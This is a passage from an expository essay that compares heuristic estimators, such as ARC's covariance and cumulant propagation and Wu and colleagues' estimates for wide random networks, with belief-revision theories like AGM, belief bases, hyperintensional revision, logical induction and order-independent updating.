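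An estimator can easily meet some of the standards and still give absurd results. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds it has received. It respects proofs, but it can violate linearity. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The tightest provable bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The estimates for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2. If A and B are each estimated at 1/2, the presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each product, and these estimates correctly add up to 1.

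### Propagating means and covariances

Christiano and colleagues also give algorithms for estimating the average output of an arithmetic circuit, a simple kind of computation in which each gate adds or multiplies two earlier values. The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Mean propagation estimates the mean of every gate in the circuit, in order. For an addition, it adds the means of the two values, and for a multiplication, it multiplies them as if the values were uncorrelated. For example, a circuit with inputs z1 and z2 might compute (z1 + z2) × (1 + z2). The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. The true average is 1, because z2 appears in both factors and the average of z2 × z2 is 1.

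Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of every variance and of the covariance between every pair of values. If a gate k multiplies i and j, and μ stands for a mean, then

μ(k) = μ(i) × μ(j) + Cov(i,j)

This formula is exact if the means and the covariance are exact. In the small circuit, the two factors have covariance 1 because they share z2, so the estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

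The algorithm also needs the covariance of the new value k with every earlier value m, and this depends on how i, j and m vary together. Their pairwise covariances do not settle that, so the algorithm assumes that the three follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, which gives

Cov(k,m) = μ(j) × Cov(i,m) + μ(i) × Cov(j,m)

Among all distributions with the given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it has the least additional structure. Christiano and colleagues report that the results are often much more reasonable than those of mean propagation, for example on shallow neural networks, but that it is easy to construct circuits where the method is worse than nothing.

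Neither algorithm uses arguments, since one tracks no covariances and the other tracks all of them. In sparse covariance propagation, an argument is a set of pairs of values whose covariances the algorithm should track. The algorithm sets every other covariance to 0. To combine several arguments, it takes the union of their sets.

Suppose h1 is the input z1, and h2 is 0.5 × z1 + 0.87 × z2. Their covariance is 0.5. The algorithm finds this only if the argument contains both the pair (h1, h2) and the pair (h1, 0.5 × z1), which is the source of the covariance. If the second pair is missing, the algorithm sets that pair's covariance to 0 when it computes the covariance of h1 and h2, and the engineer's estimate of X stays at 3.

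An argument of this kind specifies what the estimator should examine but does not contain the figure of 0.5. Such an argument can be useless or incomplete, but not false.

Taking the union also handles overlapping arguments, which caused trouble for ranks and probabilities. If one colleague lists the pairs behind the ten largest products of weights and another lists those behind the twenty largest, the union contains twenty pairs and the algorithm counts each product once. The engineer doesn't need a joint distribution over everything her colleagues might say. But this works only because both arguments list parts of the same calculation. A report that the largest product is positive is evidence about the covariance rather than part of its calculation, so she can't combine it with other arguments by taking the union.

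### Relations among three or more values

Covariances describe only pairs. For example, two fair coin tosses can each be scored as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, with the product of the two scores as a third number. Any two of these three numbers have covariance 0. But the product of all three is always 1, whereas the product of three independent numbers with mean 0 would average 0.

Cumulants measure such relations. The cumulant of one quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of three is what remains of the average of their product after one subtracts everything that their means and covariances account for:

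κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X,Y)E[Z] − Cov(X,Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y,Z)E[X]

Here E stands for the average and κ for a cumulant, not a rank. In the coin example the three-way cumulant is 1. If some of the quantities are independent of all the others, the cumulant of the whole group is 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the presumption of independence to larger groups by presuming that a cumulant is 0 unless someone has pointed it out. Cumulant propagation then works like the covariance algorithms, except that it can track groups of any size and an argument is a set of groups.

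According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation meets every standard except respect for proofs. It can return a negative estimate for a square, although a square is provably never negative. They could raise any such estimate to 0, but that would discard all the information behind it, and a simple version of this repair would also violate linearity.

### Belief bases

Logicians have a version of the recomputation view that uses belief bases. A belief base is a set of sentences that the reasoner holds in their own right, and her belief set is everything that follows from it. When she changes her mind, she changes the base and derives the rest again.

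Sven Ove Hansson, a critic of Recovery, illustrates the difference this makes with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. For Abe, these are two basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are the same. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, because that belief never depended on the party. Bob concludes that she won't.

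Ann and Ben also had the same beliefs on different bases, and the difference in their bases explains their opposite conclusions without plausibility orderings. Ann's base contains "p or q" and the report that p is true, and Ben's contains "if q, then p" and the same report. When each replaces the report with "p is false", Ann's base implies q and Ben's implies that q is false.

Bases also avoid the trouble with Recovery. The man who read about Cleopatra has two basic beliefs, that she had a son and that she had a daughter. When he stops believing that she had a child, he has to remove both. The conditional "if she had a child, she had a son" followed from the first belief but was never in the base, so he loses it too. If he then learns that she had a child, he adds that sentence but doesn't regain his beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

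The engineer can also use a base. Suppose hers contains the three unit variances, the formula for X and the three presumptions. Argument a contradicts only "Cov(h1,h2) = 0", so she replaces that sentence. She gives up "X = 3" without having to decide to, because it was never in the base. Argument b then contradicts only "Cov(h2,h3) = 0", so she replaces that too, and her estimate becomes 3.2. Each argument is compatible with only one largest part of the base, so she needs no entrenchment ordering to choose between candidates. She also does not risk forgetting a when she hears b, whereas with natural or restrained revision she might forget it.

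She would need an ordering if new information contradicted several basic beliefs together but none of them alone. If she learned only that X is not 3, she would have to give up at least one of the three presumptions, and the base doesn't determine which.

### Withdrawing an argument

A belief base stores presumptions as sentences, while a heuristic estimator has them built into its rule G. The engineer deletes the sentence "Cov(h1,h2) = 0" from her base when she accepts a. If she later finds a mistake in a and deletes it too, the base contains nothing about this covariance, and she can't calculate X. G applies the presumption whenever the arguments don't cover the covariance, so a heuristic estimator uses it again once a is deleted.

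For example, suppose she has a and b, and her estimate is 3.2. She begins to doubt a and takes it out, which leaves {b} and an estimate of 2.2. If she checks the calculation and finds it was right, she puts a back and returns to 3.2. This works for any estimator that depends only on the set of arguments, because she has the same set as before. With ranks, she could undo an update only if she remembered how firmly she had held the earlier belief, whereas here she has to remember the other arguments.

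If *a* really was wrong, a later test showing only that the two units are correlated does not bring back the figure of 0.5, because nothing left in her set implies it. Under Recovery, the same test did bring it back.

### The cost of keeping everything

The drawback is that she can't discard anything. On the graded view, her table of possible covariances has five rows however many reports she receives, but on the recomputation view, the set of arguments grows with each new one, and she has to go through all of it whenever she wants an estimate. A program could save the intermediate values that a new argument doesn't affect, but it would only reach the same answer faster.

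For a circuit with n gates, full covariance propagation takes a number of steps proportional to n², while the sparse version takes a number proportional to the size of the circuit plus the number of pairs in the union. The difference is much greater for larger groups, since a layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million groups of three and about 175 million groups of four. Christiano and colleagues note that for large cumulants, tracking only a chosen set can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial, which can make an otherwise impossible computation feasible in practice.

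So the quality of the estimate depends on which relations someone chose to track. The engineer had a good reason to learn about a, but if she stops there, her estimate is 4, which is further from the true value of 2 than her original estimate of 3.

### Random networks

The method that Wu and colleagues used to beat sampling on untrained networks is a form of cumulant propagation, redesigned so that its errors shrink as networks get wider. It tracks all cumulants of groups up to some maximum size K. Passing them through a layer's weights is exact, because the cumulants of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums of cumulants. The difficulty comes with the nonlinear function φ that each unit then applies. If the inputs Zi and Zj to two units follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, the covariance of the outputs is

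Cov(φ(Zi), φ(Zj)) = Σ (1/k!) × f_k(i) × f_k(j) × Cov(Zi, Zj)^k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the numbers f_k describe the shape of φ around each unit's typical inputs. The algorithm keeps only the first few terms. For two different units in a wide layer, the covariance is small, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. For a unit paired with itself, the covariance is the variance, which is about as large in a wide layer as in a narrow one, and the discarded terms matter.

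Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cases where the same unit appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order up. With these two changes, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. When they removed the changes, the error stopped falling with width.

They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where ε is the allowed error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. Their experiments used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers,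 and by much less with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in its summary of the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for the hardware. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since set up a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve the algorithms for random networks.

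The results are good evidence that a rule of this kind can produce accurate numbers, but they show little about combining arguments, because there are none to combine. In a random network no relation stands out in advance, so the algorithm tracks every group up to size K, and the only choice is K. Even here, raising K can make the estimate worse if the network is narrow.

Wu and colleagues also tried training a network on such estimates. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the estimated error in place of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

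### Advice about trained networks

In a trained network, particular relations among many units can matter far more than those within the small groups that the algorithm tracks. ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice" about which relations to track. In sparse covariance propagation, arguments supply such advice, so trained networks will be the real test of the recomputation view.

Since 2025, ARC's goal has been what the Alignment Research Center calls the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of the number of weights, such that the estimator

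- takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on N samples
- has a squared error no larger than one would expect from those N samples
- works by deduction from the network's structure, a condition that ARC has not formally defined

The limit on length bounds the storage needed. But as stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes this loophole by giving the network a second input, a context chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, and a short explanation cannot contain the answers for all of them.

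The estimator now also computes some things itself, whereas in 2022 it only combined the arguments it was given. ARC's newer examples include a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 about 49% of the time, where a naive argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. The explanation then only needs to show that the other ninety bits don't matter, because the estimator can try the 1,024 settings itself.

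ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program that monitored the search can report this, but there may be no short way to verify it, so the estimator has to accept the report unchecked. Unlike a list of pairs, advice can therefore be false, and an engineer who relied on it would need a way to withdraw it.

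The most detailed attempt so far concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work for these networks, because the largest cumulants need not be those of small groups of variables. ARC instead writes the network as a polynomial in the inputs and supplies tables of its coefficients as advice. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of combinations of these tables. In 2025, ARC believed that the tables would fit within the length limit and that a program could learn them during training, but it had made only partial progress on the sums.

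For most trained networks, even tiny ones, no one can yet produce an estimate from structure that matches sampling. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling in this way for most of the larger ones, including a model with just 432 parameters.

ARC hopes to collect the advice while the network is learning. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a process that detects structure as training adds it to the model, turns that structure into advice, estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure and then trains the model to reduce the estimate. The engineer's three arguments stay true because her network does not change, but each training step changes the weights and may make earlier advice slightly wrong. ARC wants to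 update the advice a little at each step instead of starting again. The estimate would still come from the current advice alone, but a program would revise that advice. In this respect the process goes beyond the recomputation view, because neither the union of arguments nor the six standards includes a method for revising advice.

### Whether any estimator now meets the standards

In 2022 no known estimator met all six standards, and that still seems to be true. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues still described the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm, and they proposed the further requirement that it should not be able to predict its own errors. Wu and colleagues report their algorithm's error for a given amount of computation, but they do not claim that it respects proofs, the standard that the original cumulant propagation failed.

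ARC has changed what it measures more than it has solved the original problem. Anyone can check the new goal with an experiment, and ARC credits the change of goal with leading it to the details that made the algorithm accurate. But Wu and colleagues' guarantee is an average over random weights, so an estimator could satisfy it and still return an impossible value, such as a negative variance, for a particular network.

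## Whether a theory of perfect reasoners can describe learning a mathematical argument

AGM and Bayesian conditioning both describe a reasoner who has done every computation in advance, an idealization called logical omniscience. This is a problem when a person learns a piece of mathematics, as the engineer did when argument a moved her estimate from 3 to 4. A heuristic estimator has done only the computations in its set of arguments, so a new argument can change its estimate even if the conclusion already followed from the weights.

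### The objection in steps

1. The engineer knows the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Every covariance in the network follows from these. Argument a is the calculation that derives Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5 from them.
3. A belief set contains all its own consequences, so K already contains "Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5".
4. Revising a consistent K by a sentence it already contains changes nothing.
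5. An AGM reasoner therefore learns nothing from argument a.

Step 4 follows from Vacuity and Closure. If K is consistent and contains p, it does not contain ¬p, so K\*p = K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}) = K. An AGM reasoner who has the weights therefore starts at the correct estimate of 2, and her alarm never goes off.

The qualitative account of the engineer's revisions avoided this by leaving the weights out of K, which denies step 1. But this treats a calculation like a report from a stranger. She accepts the figure of 0.5 because she can follow its derivation from weights she already has. Without the weights, K lacks the premises of the argument, and by Success she would accept a figure from a botched calculation in the same way.

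Her plausibility ordering has a related fault. Once the weights are fixed, each covariance can have only one value. The world she found most plausible, in which all three are 0, is then not a possible world.

### Equivalent descriptions

Extensionality adds a further difficulty because it makes a reasoner treat logically equivalent sentences alike. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small circuit with three input bits. Working through its eight possible inputs shows that it outputs 1 just when the second bit is 0 and the first and third differ. This description is equivalent to the original, which refers to two intermediate values. But someone who presumes that every step is independent gets a probability of 30/64 for an output of 1 from the original description, and the correct 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 from the new one. For an AGM reasoner, the new description is no more useful than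 the original.

A heuristic estimator that met the proposed standards would have a weaker form of Extensionality. A proof that X = Y also proves that X − Y ≥ 0 and that Y − X ≥ 0. If the estimator respects both proofs, linearity forces it to give X and Y the same estimate. Until the proofs are in S, the two estimates can differ even if X = Y.

### Conditioning on what one already knows

Probabilities do not avoid the problem. The usual axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and a consequence of some evidence must be at least as probable as the evidence. If the engineer is certain of the weights, she also has to be certain of every covariance, although she has calculated none of them. Conditioning on a sentence t that has probability 1 then changes nothing, since

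P(h|t) = P(h∧t) / P(t) = P(h)

So only someone without the weights could have used the table in which she spread her confidence over five possible covariances. Ranks don't help either, because a sentence that combines the actual weights with a covariance of 0 is a contradiction and so has rank ∞.

Mathematicians reason sensibly with probabilities that these rules forbid. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. The answer is no, by Fermat's last theorem, so a perfect Bayesian gives a solution probability 0. Someone who knows no proof, and presumes that sums of two fourth powers are unrelated to fourth powers, gets 2.8%. She can then improve the estimate as follows:

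- She checks the case where a is 6 and b is no larger, finds no solution, and goes down to 2.3%.
- She notices that if a and b share a factor, dividing by it gives a smaller solution, so she needs to count only pairs without a common factor. This leaves 1.4%.
- She allows for the fact that fourth powers and sums of them are both more common at the lower end of the range, which raises the estimate to 1.7%.
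- She allows for the remainders that fourth powers leave when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

For cubes the estimate changes more sharply. The same presumption predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1, but only about three are expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, an outcome the heuristic gave a probability of about 5%. Then someone notices an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Conditioning cannot lower a probability from 1 to 0, and a perfect Bayesian would have been certain of the identity from the start.

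### Beliefs as commitments

Isaac Levi reads a belief set as a set of commitments. This answers the objection that nobody is omniscient, because people typically fall short of their commitments in performance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds. On this reading, she was committed to "X = 2" when she accepted the weights, and argument a made her aware of part of that commitment.

This leaves every AGM postulate intact, but the theory no longer covers the engineer's revision. Argument a changed only her performance, not her commitments. Measured against those commitments, estimates of 3, 4 and 17 are all wrong, so the theory gives her no reason to prefer 4 to 17 after hearing a. Berto (2018), in *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, similarly complains that an account of conditional commitments still leaves us without a logic of what real agents believe.

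There is a good reason to keep the idealization in cases where failures of calculation make no difference, such as that of the man who can't find his latchkey. *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge* (Rossi and Rosenkranz, 2025) mentions the philosopher Timothy Williamson's warning that logicians risk overfitting if they complicate their theories to fit every lapse of ordinary reasoners. But the engineer's estimate changed only because she had not already done the calculation.

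### Reasoners with limited resources

Belief bases look more promising, because the engineer holds only some sentences in their own right, but the standard operations on a base still use full logical consequence. If her base contains the weights, the input distribution, the formula for X and her three presumptions, it is inconsistent, because the weights imply that the covariances are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6.

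When she hears argument a, she has to find the largest parts of her base that do not imply that Cov(h1,h2) differs from 0.5. These parts must be consistent, because an inconsistent part implies everything. If she keeps the weights, the distribution and the formula, she therefore has to give up all three presumptions. She then arrives at X = 2 without having heard b or c, but to do this she would have had to make all three calculations herself.

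Contraction on an ordinary belief base need not satisfy the AGM postulate of Recovery, but it still assumes logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the postulates that characterize contractions of a consistent belief set generated from a finite base, and they include Closure and Extensionality.

*Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (Wassermann 1998) changes the model of the reasoner as well as what the reasoner stores. It distinguishes beliefs by whether the agent represents them explicitly, whether they are active, and whether the agent fully accepts them or holds them provisionally. In the published version, which has the same title, about half a dozen basic operations modify the agent's belief state, and the set of explicit beliefs is typically finite. A finite set can't contain all its consequences, so Closure fails for explicit beliefs.

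This fits the engineer well. The weights are among her explicit beliefs, and her presumptions could be provisional ones. "Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5" is at first neither explicit nor active. She attends to the steps of her colleague's argument one by one, and after checking the last she accepts the conclusion and drops the presumption it contradicts. She still presumes that the other two covariances are 0, and her estimate is 4. But the categories describe the status of a belief and don't supply the value, here 0, that she should presume before she has calculated anything.

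Alechina, Jago and Logan prove in *Resource-bounded Belief Revision and Contraction* that an agent with limited computing power can still satisfy all but one of the basic AGM postulates for contraction. Their contraction algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the agent's state and program. Such an agent cannot be expected to draw every classical consequence of its beliefs. Delgrande and colleagues note that the best programs for reasoning in classical propositional logic take exponential time in the worst case, and that few people expect this to change.

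Delgrande and colleagues ask how weak a logic can be while still supporting AGM revision. They find that it needs little more than sentences and worlds in which those sentences are true. They have to add one postulate and a matching constraint on plausibility orderings, but both hold automatically in classical logic. In one of their examples, the logic is so simple that a belief set amounts to a list of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences. The AGM postulates can therefore still be used when "consequence" means consequence in some weaker logic.

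A weaker logic doesn't solve the engineer's problem. It would have to be strong enough to derive X from three covariances but too weak to derive a covariance from the weights, although both calculations consist of additions and multiplications. The standard definition of consequence in belief revision also requires that Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A), so whatever follows from her conclusions already follows from her premises. If the logic contains each step of argument a, it contains the entire argument, and she already believes the result. If it lacks a step, she can't follow the argument when her colleague shows it to her.

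She could instead count steps, and believe whatever she can derive in ten steps but not what takes a thousand. This describes learning from an argument quite naturally, since a colleague who gives her an intermediate result shortens the remaining derivation. But her beliefs are then not closed under any consequence relation of the standard kind, so she has to give up Closure itself and not just its classical version.

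### Revision that depends on subject matter

Berto gives up both Closure and Extensionality and keeps Success. The resulting theory is hyperintensional, which means that it can distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Berto keeps the plausibility ordering of worlds but also gives every sentence a topic. After revising by p, an agent believes q if and only if

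- q is true in all the most plausible p-worlds, and
- the topic of q is part of the topic of p.

If you learn that Mike is in New Zealand, you may conclude that he is in Oceania without concluding that he is in Oceania or on the planet Kepler-442b, which follows logically but mentions a planet you may never have heard of. Equivalent inputs can also have different effects. Someone who hears that she has a one in three chance of making a shortlist may decide that she should apply, but would not have if she had heard that she had a two in three chance of failing. A contradictory input no longer makes her believe everything, because most sentences have nothing to do with its topic. *Dynamic hyperintensional belief revision* develops the approach further for agents who do not know all a priori truths.

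This allows for a difference between the two descriptions of the circuit, since only one mentions intermediate values. But an agent can grasp a topic and still be bad at the mathematics, and Rossi and Rosenkranz show that theories of this type do not distinguish the two abilities. Their example is the trefoil knot. Every trefoil is chiral, meaning that no amount of moving and rotating turns it into its mirror image, but seeing this takes either some topology or a lot of imaginative effort.

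In the theories they criticize, an agent can know that a shape is a trefoil without knowing that it is chiral, because she may not have grasped the topic of chirality. Now suppose she knows only the weaker claim that the shape is a trefoil or chiral. This claim includes the topic of chirality and is true only in possible worlds where the shape is chiral. She therefore automatically knows that the shape is chiral, although knowing the stronger claim, that it is a trefoil, would not guarantee this.

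Rossi and Rosenkranz write about knowledge, but Berto's rule for belief has the same two conditions and the same result. Suppose the engineer firmly believes the weights, and her colleague tells her only that Cov(h1,h2) either is 0.5 or isn't. The covariance is 0.5 in every possible world with those weights, and the colleague's remark has made it part of the topic. She therefore comes to believe that it is 0.5, although she has calculated nothing and the remark contained no information.

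A possible repair is to admit impossible worlds, such as one with the actual weights and a covariance of 0. Rossi and Rosenkranz accept that this blocks the inference about knots, but object that nothing in the theory determines which impossible worlds to include. A logician who includes exactly those that the agent has not yet ruled out has assumed the answer instead of deriving it. For the engineer, this would mean first deciding which calculations she can do and then building a model to match.

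Berto does not claim to remove every kind of omniscience, arguing that a logic for agents with no idealization would be too complicated or too weak to be interesting. That seems a fair defense of the theory for its own purposes. The theory explains why people fail to draw conclusions about things they are not thinking of. But the engineer was thinking about the covariance of h1 and h2 all along and had a presumption about it, so the explanation does not cover this case.

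### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

Bayesians have their own ways to relax omniscience. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a sentence should count as possible for a person until she knows it to be false, even if it contradicts logic. Haim Gaifman later proposed that a reasoner's probabilities need to fit together only across a limited set of sentences, not the whole language. Under either proposal, the engineer's table of five covariances is legitimate again. She can have all the weights and still give a covariance of 0 a probability of 0.4. When she works through argument a, she rules out the other values in the usual way.

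Letting a reasoner be uncertain about logical consequences means giving up the probabilistic counterparts of Closure and Extensionality. She can be certain of some premises but uncertain of what follows from them, and she can give equivalent sentences different probabilities. Someone who had already done the calculation could win money from her without risk, but only by knowing something that she doesn't. This is a less serious fault than accepting two bets that visibly guarantee a loss. The larger problem is that letting her be uncertain doesn't settle which probabilities she should choose.

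She could keep the ordinary axioms by pretending not to have the weights, treating the network as a random draw and conditioning only on facts that someone had proved about it. Number theorists do something similar with the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. Christiano and colleagues object that people judge informally which questions such a model suits, and that it needs corrections such as those for twin primes. If people may add any proven property of the primes and treat them as a random set with that property, they can reach any conclusion. So this approach needs a rule for choosing which facts to condition on, and finding one is much the same problem as finding a good heuristic estimator.

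Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does produce definite probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market where traders buy and sell tickets that pay a dollar if a mathematical sentence is true. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders who notice a pattern among settled sentences bet on it, which moves the prices of similar sentences before anyone proves them. In the limit, the prices satisfy the usual probability axioms, so the reasoner approaches omniscience but never reaches it.

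Christiano and colleagues do not think that methods of this kind amount to a heuristic estimator. The methods mainly ensure that a reasoner who has seen whether a statement holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually predicts the next case well. Such a reasoner would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it saw the heuristic argument for it. It would come to trust arguments of that type only after seeing them make good predictions, because it does not recognize a valid argument just by reading it.

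The objection applies to only part of the engineer's reasoning. Argument a is a proof that Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5, and a logical inductor gives a sentence a price close to a dollar once someone has proved it. The two methods differ on the other two covariances. A heuristic estimator presumes they are 0 because nobody has pointed out a relation between the units, while a logical inductor would have to learn from earlier cases that such covariances average about 0. It could collect plenty of cases for wide random networks. In a trained network, however, an argument may involve a kind of relation that nobody has seen before, so the inductor would have no earlier cases to learn from.

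Christiano and colleagues concede that mathematicians are in the same position as the logical inductor, since they trust heuristic arguments partly because such arguments have worked. A neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might also become a good estimator. Christiano and colleagues want an explicit statement of the rule that such a learner would acquire. They think theories of inductive reasoning could help set the standards for judging a proposed rule, but those theories do not supply the rule.

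## Whether the order and repetition of arguments should matter

A perfect reasoner would know the conclusions of a, b and c as soon as she had the weights. The engineer gets the arguments one at a time, in an order that may depend only on which colleague finishes first, and she may hear one of them twice. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator whose results don't depend on the order or repetition of arguments, whereas the result of AGM revision does depend on the order.

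### Why Success makes the order matter

Let p be any sentence that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction. The proof takes three lines:

1. If a reasoner revises by p and then by ¬p, Success makes her believe ¬p, and Consistency prevents her from also believing p.
2. If she revises by ¬p and then by p, she believes p and not ¬p, for the same reasons.
3. The two sequences contain the same inputs but end in different beliefs, whatever she believed at the start.

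A better plausibility ordering would not help, because the proof holds for all of them.

For the engineer, let p be "X is above 3.5", the condition that sets off her alarm. Argument a alone gives an estimate of 4, so its verdict is "above". Argument b alone gives 2.2, so its verdict is "not above". Together they give 3.2, which is also "not above". Suppose her colleagues tell her only the verdicts and she revises by each in turn. She ends up with the right answer if b's verdict comes last, but if a's comes last, she believes that X is above 3.5 and the alarm goes off. Argument c's verdict is also "not above", so of the six possible orders of all three arguments, the two that end with a give a false alarm.

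The arguments are consistent, because Cov(h1,h2) can be 0.5 while Cov(h2,h3) is −0.4, so the proof does not apply to what a and b establish. The verdicts conflict because each colleague filled the gaps in one argument with presumptions that the other argument overturns. If the engineer revises by the two covariances and then works out the verdict, she reaches 3.2 in either order under both lexicographic revision and the rank-based operator. She does not under natural revision, but that is a fault of the operator, not a consequence of Success.

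Order has some effect even under lexicographic revision. Hearing a and then b leaves her with the same beliefs as hearing b and then a, but with a different ordering of worlds. If she later learns that one of the two figures is wrong, but not which, she keeps the one she heard last. Her estimate is then 2.2 if that was b, and 4 if it was a.

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern describe a setting in which this cannot happen. If every observation counts as knowledge, observations cannot contradict each other, so nobody revises by p and then by ¬p. Learning p and then q is the same as learning both at once, so the order makes no difference. They suspect that many researchers have such observations in mind when they judge whether a postulate is reasonable. The engineer could treat her colleagues' calculations as knowledge, but then she could never accept that one of them contained a mistake.

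### Setting a degree of belief or shifting it

The result of a rule that uses numbers can still depend on the order of the arguments. Suppose the engineer gives a probability of 0.2 to the sentence "h1 and h2 are correlated". One argument leads her to set the probability to 0.6, and another leads her to set it to 0.3. She ends at 0.3 if she considers the arguments in that order and at 0.6 if she considers them in the reverse order.

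Jeffrey's rule works this way, because its input is the new probability of the evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) credits Diaconis and Zabell with the general result that the rule can give different answers when the order of two pieces of uncertain evidence is reversed.

In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a different input, a number β that measures how strongly an experience supports p:

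P′(p) = β × P(p) / (β × P(p) + P(¬p))

Jeffrey's rule then adjusts the rest of the reasoner's beliefs to fit. The formula multiplies the odds of p (the probability of p divided by the probability of ¬p) by β. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1/4. An argument with β = 6 raises the odds to 3/2, which is a probability of 0.6. An argument with β = 1/3 then lowers them to 1/2, a probability of 1/3. In the opposite order, the odds fall to 1/12 and then rise to 1/2. The result is the same because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

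Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, concludes that concern about the order sensitivity of Jeffrey's rule is unjustified. On this account, two people learn the same thing when their odds change by the same factor, not when they end up with the same probability. Raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 6, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies them by only 3.5. So two engineers who set their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3 in opposite orders have received different evidence, and it is unsurprising that they end up disagreeing.

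In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (2021), Wagner reports that Jeffrey once tried to make the order of updates irrelevant by measuring change with relevance quotients, which divide the new probability by the old one, instead of comparing odds. Relevance quotients are the wrong measure because they can give probabilities above 1. A quotient of 3 takes a probability of 0.2 to 0.6, but it would take 0.5 to 1.5. Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed the mistake in print.

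Field's rule also works when the arguments concern different sentences. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, start with two sentences, E and F, whose four combinations have probabilities in these proportions:

| | Both | Only E | Only F | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Factors from a report that favors E | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Factors from a report that favors F | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
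| After both reports, simplified | 18 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Each column is a product of three numbers, so either report can come first.

Pettigrew and Weisberg study how to respond to other people's opinions. Someone who is 40% confident that a candidate will win reads a columnist who is 80% confident and equally well informed. Splitting the difference gives 60%. If a second columnist is 20% confident, splitting the difference again gives 40%, but reading the columnists in the opposite order gives 55%, because the last one read counts for half of the final opinion. If the reader instead multiplies her odds by each columnist's odds, she moves to about 73% and then back to 40%, and she would also end at 40% in the opposite order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, given four modest conditions, this is the only way of combining two opinions that never depends on order when Jeffrey's rule is used to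 update the reader's other opinions. One condition is that the two opinions count equally, so the result does not cover a columnist who knows more than the reader.

The same choice arises for ranks. The two-sided rank of p is κ(¬p) − κ(p), which is positive if the reasoner believes p and negative if she disbelieves it. Suppose it is −2, and she receives one argument of strength 3 for p and one of strength 2 against it. The result is −1 whether she adds 3 or subtracts 2 first. If each argument instead set the two-sided rank to a particular value, as in Spohn's rule, the last argument would determine the result.

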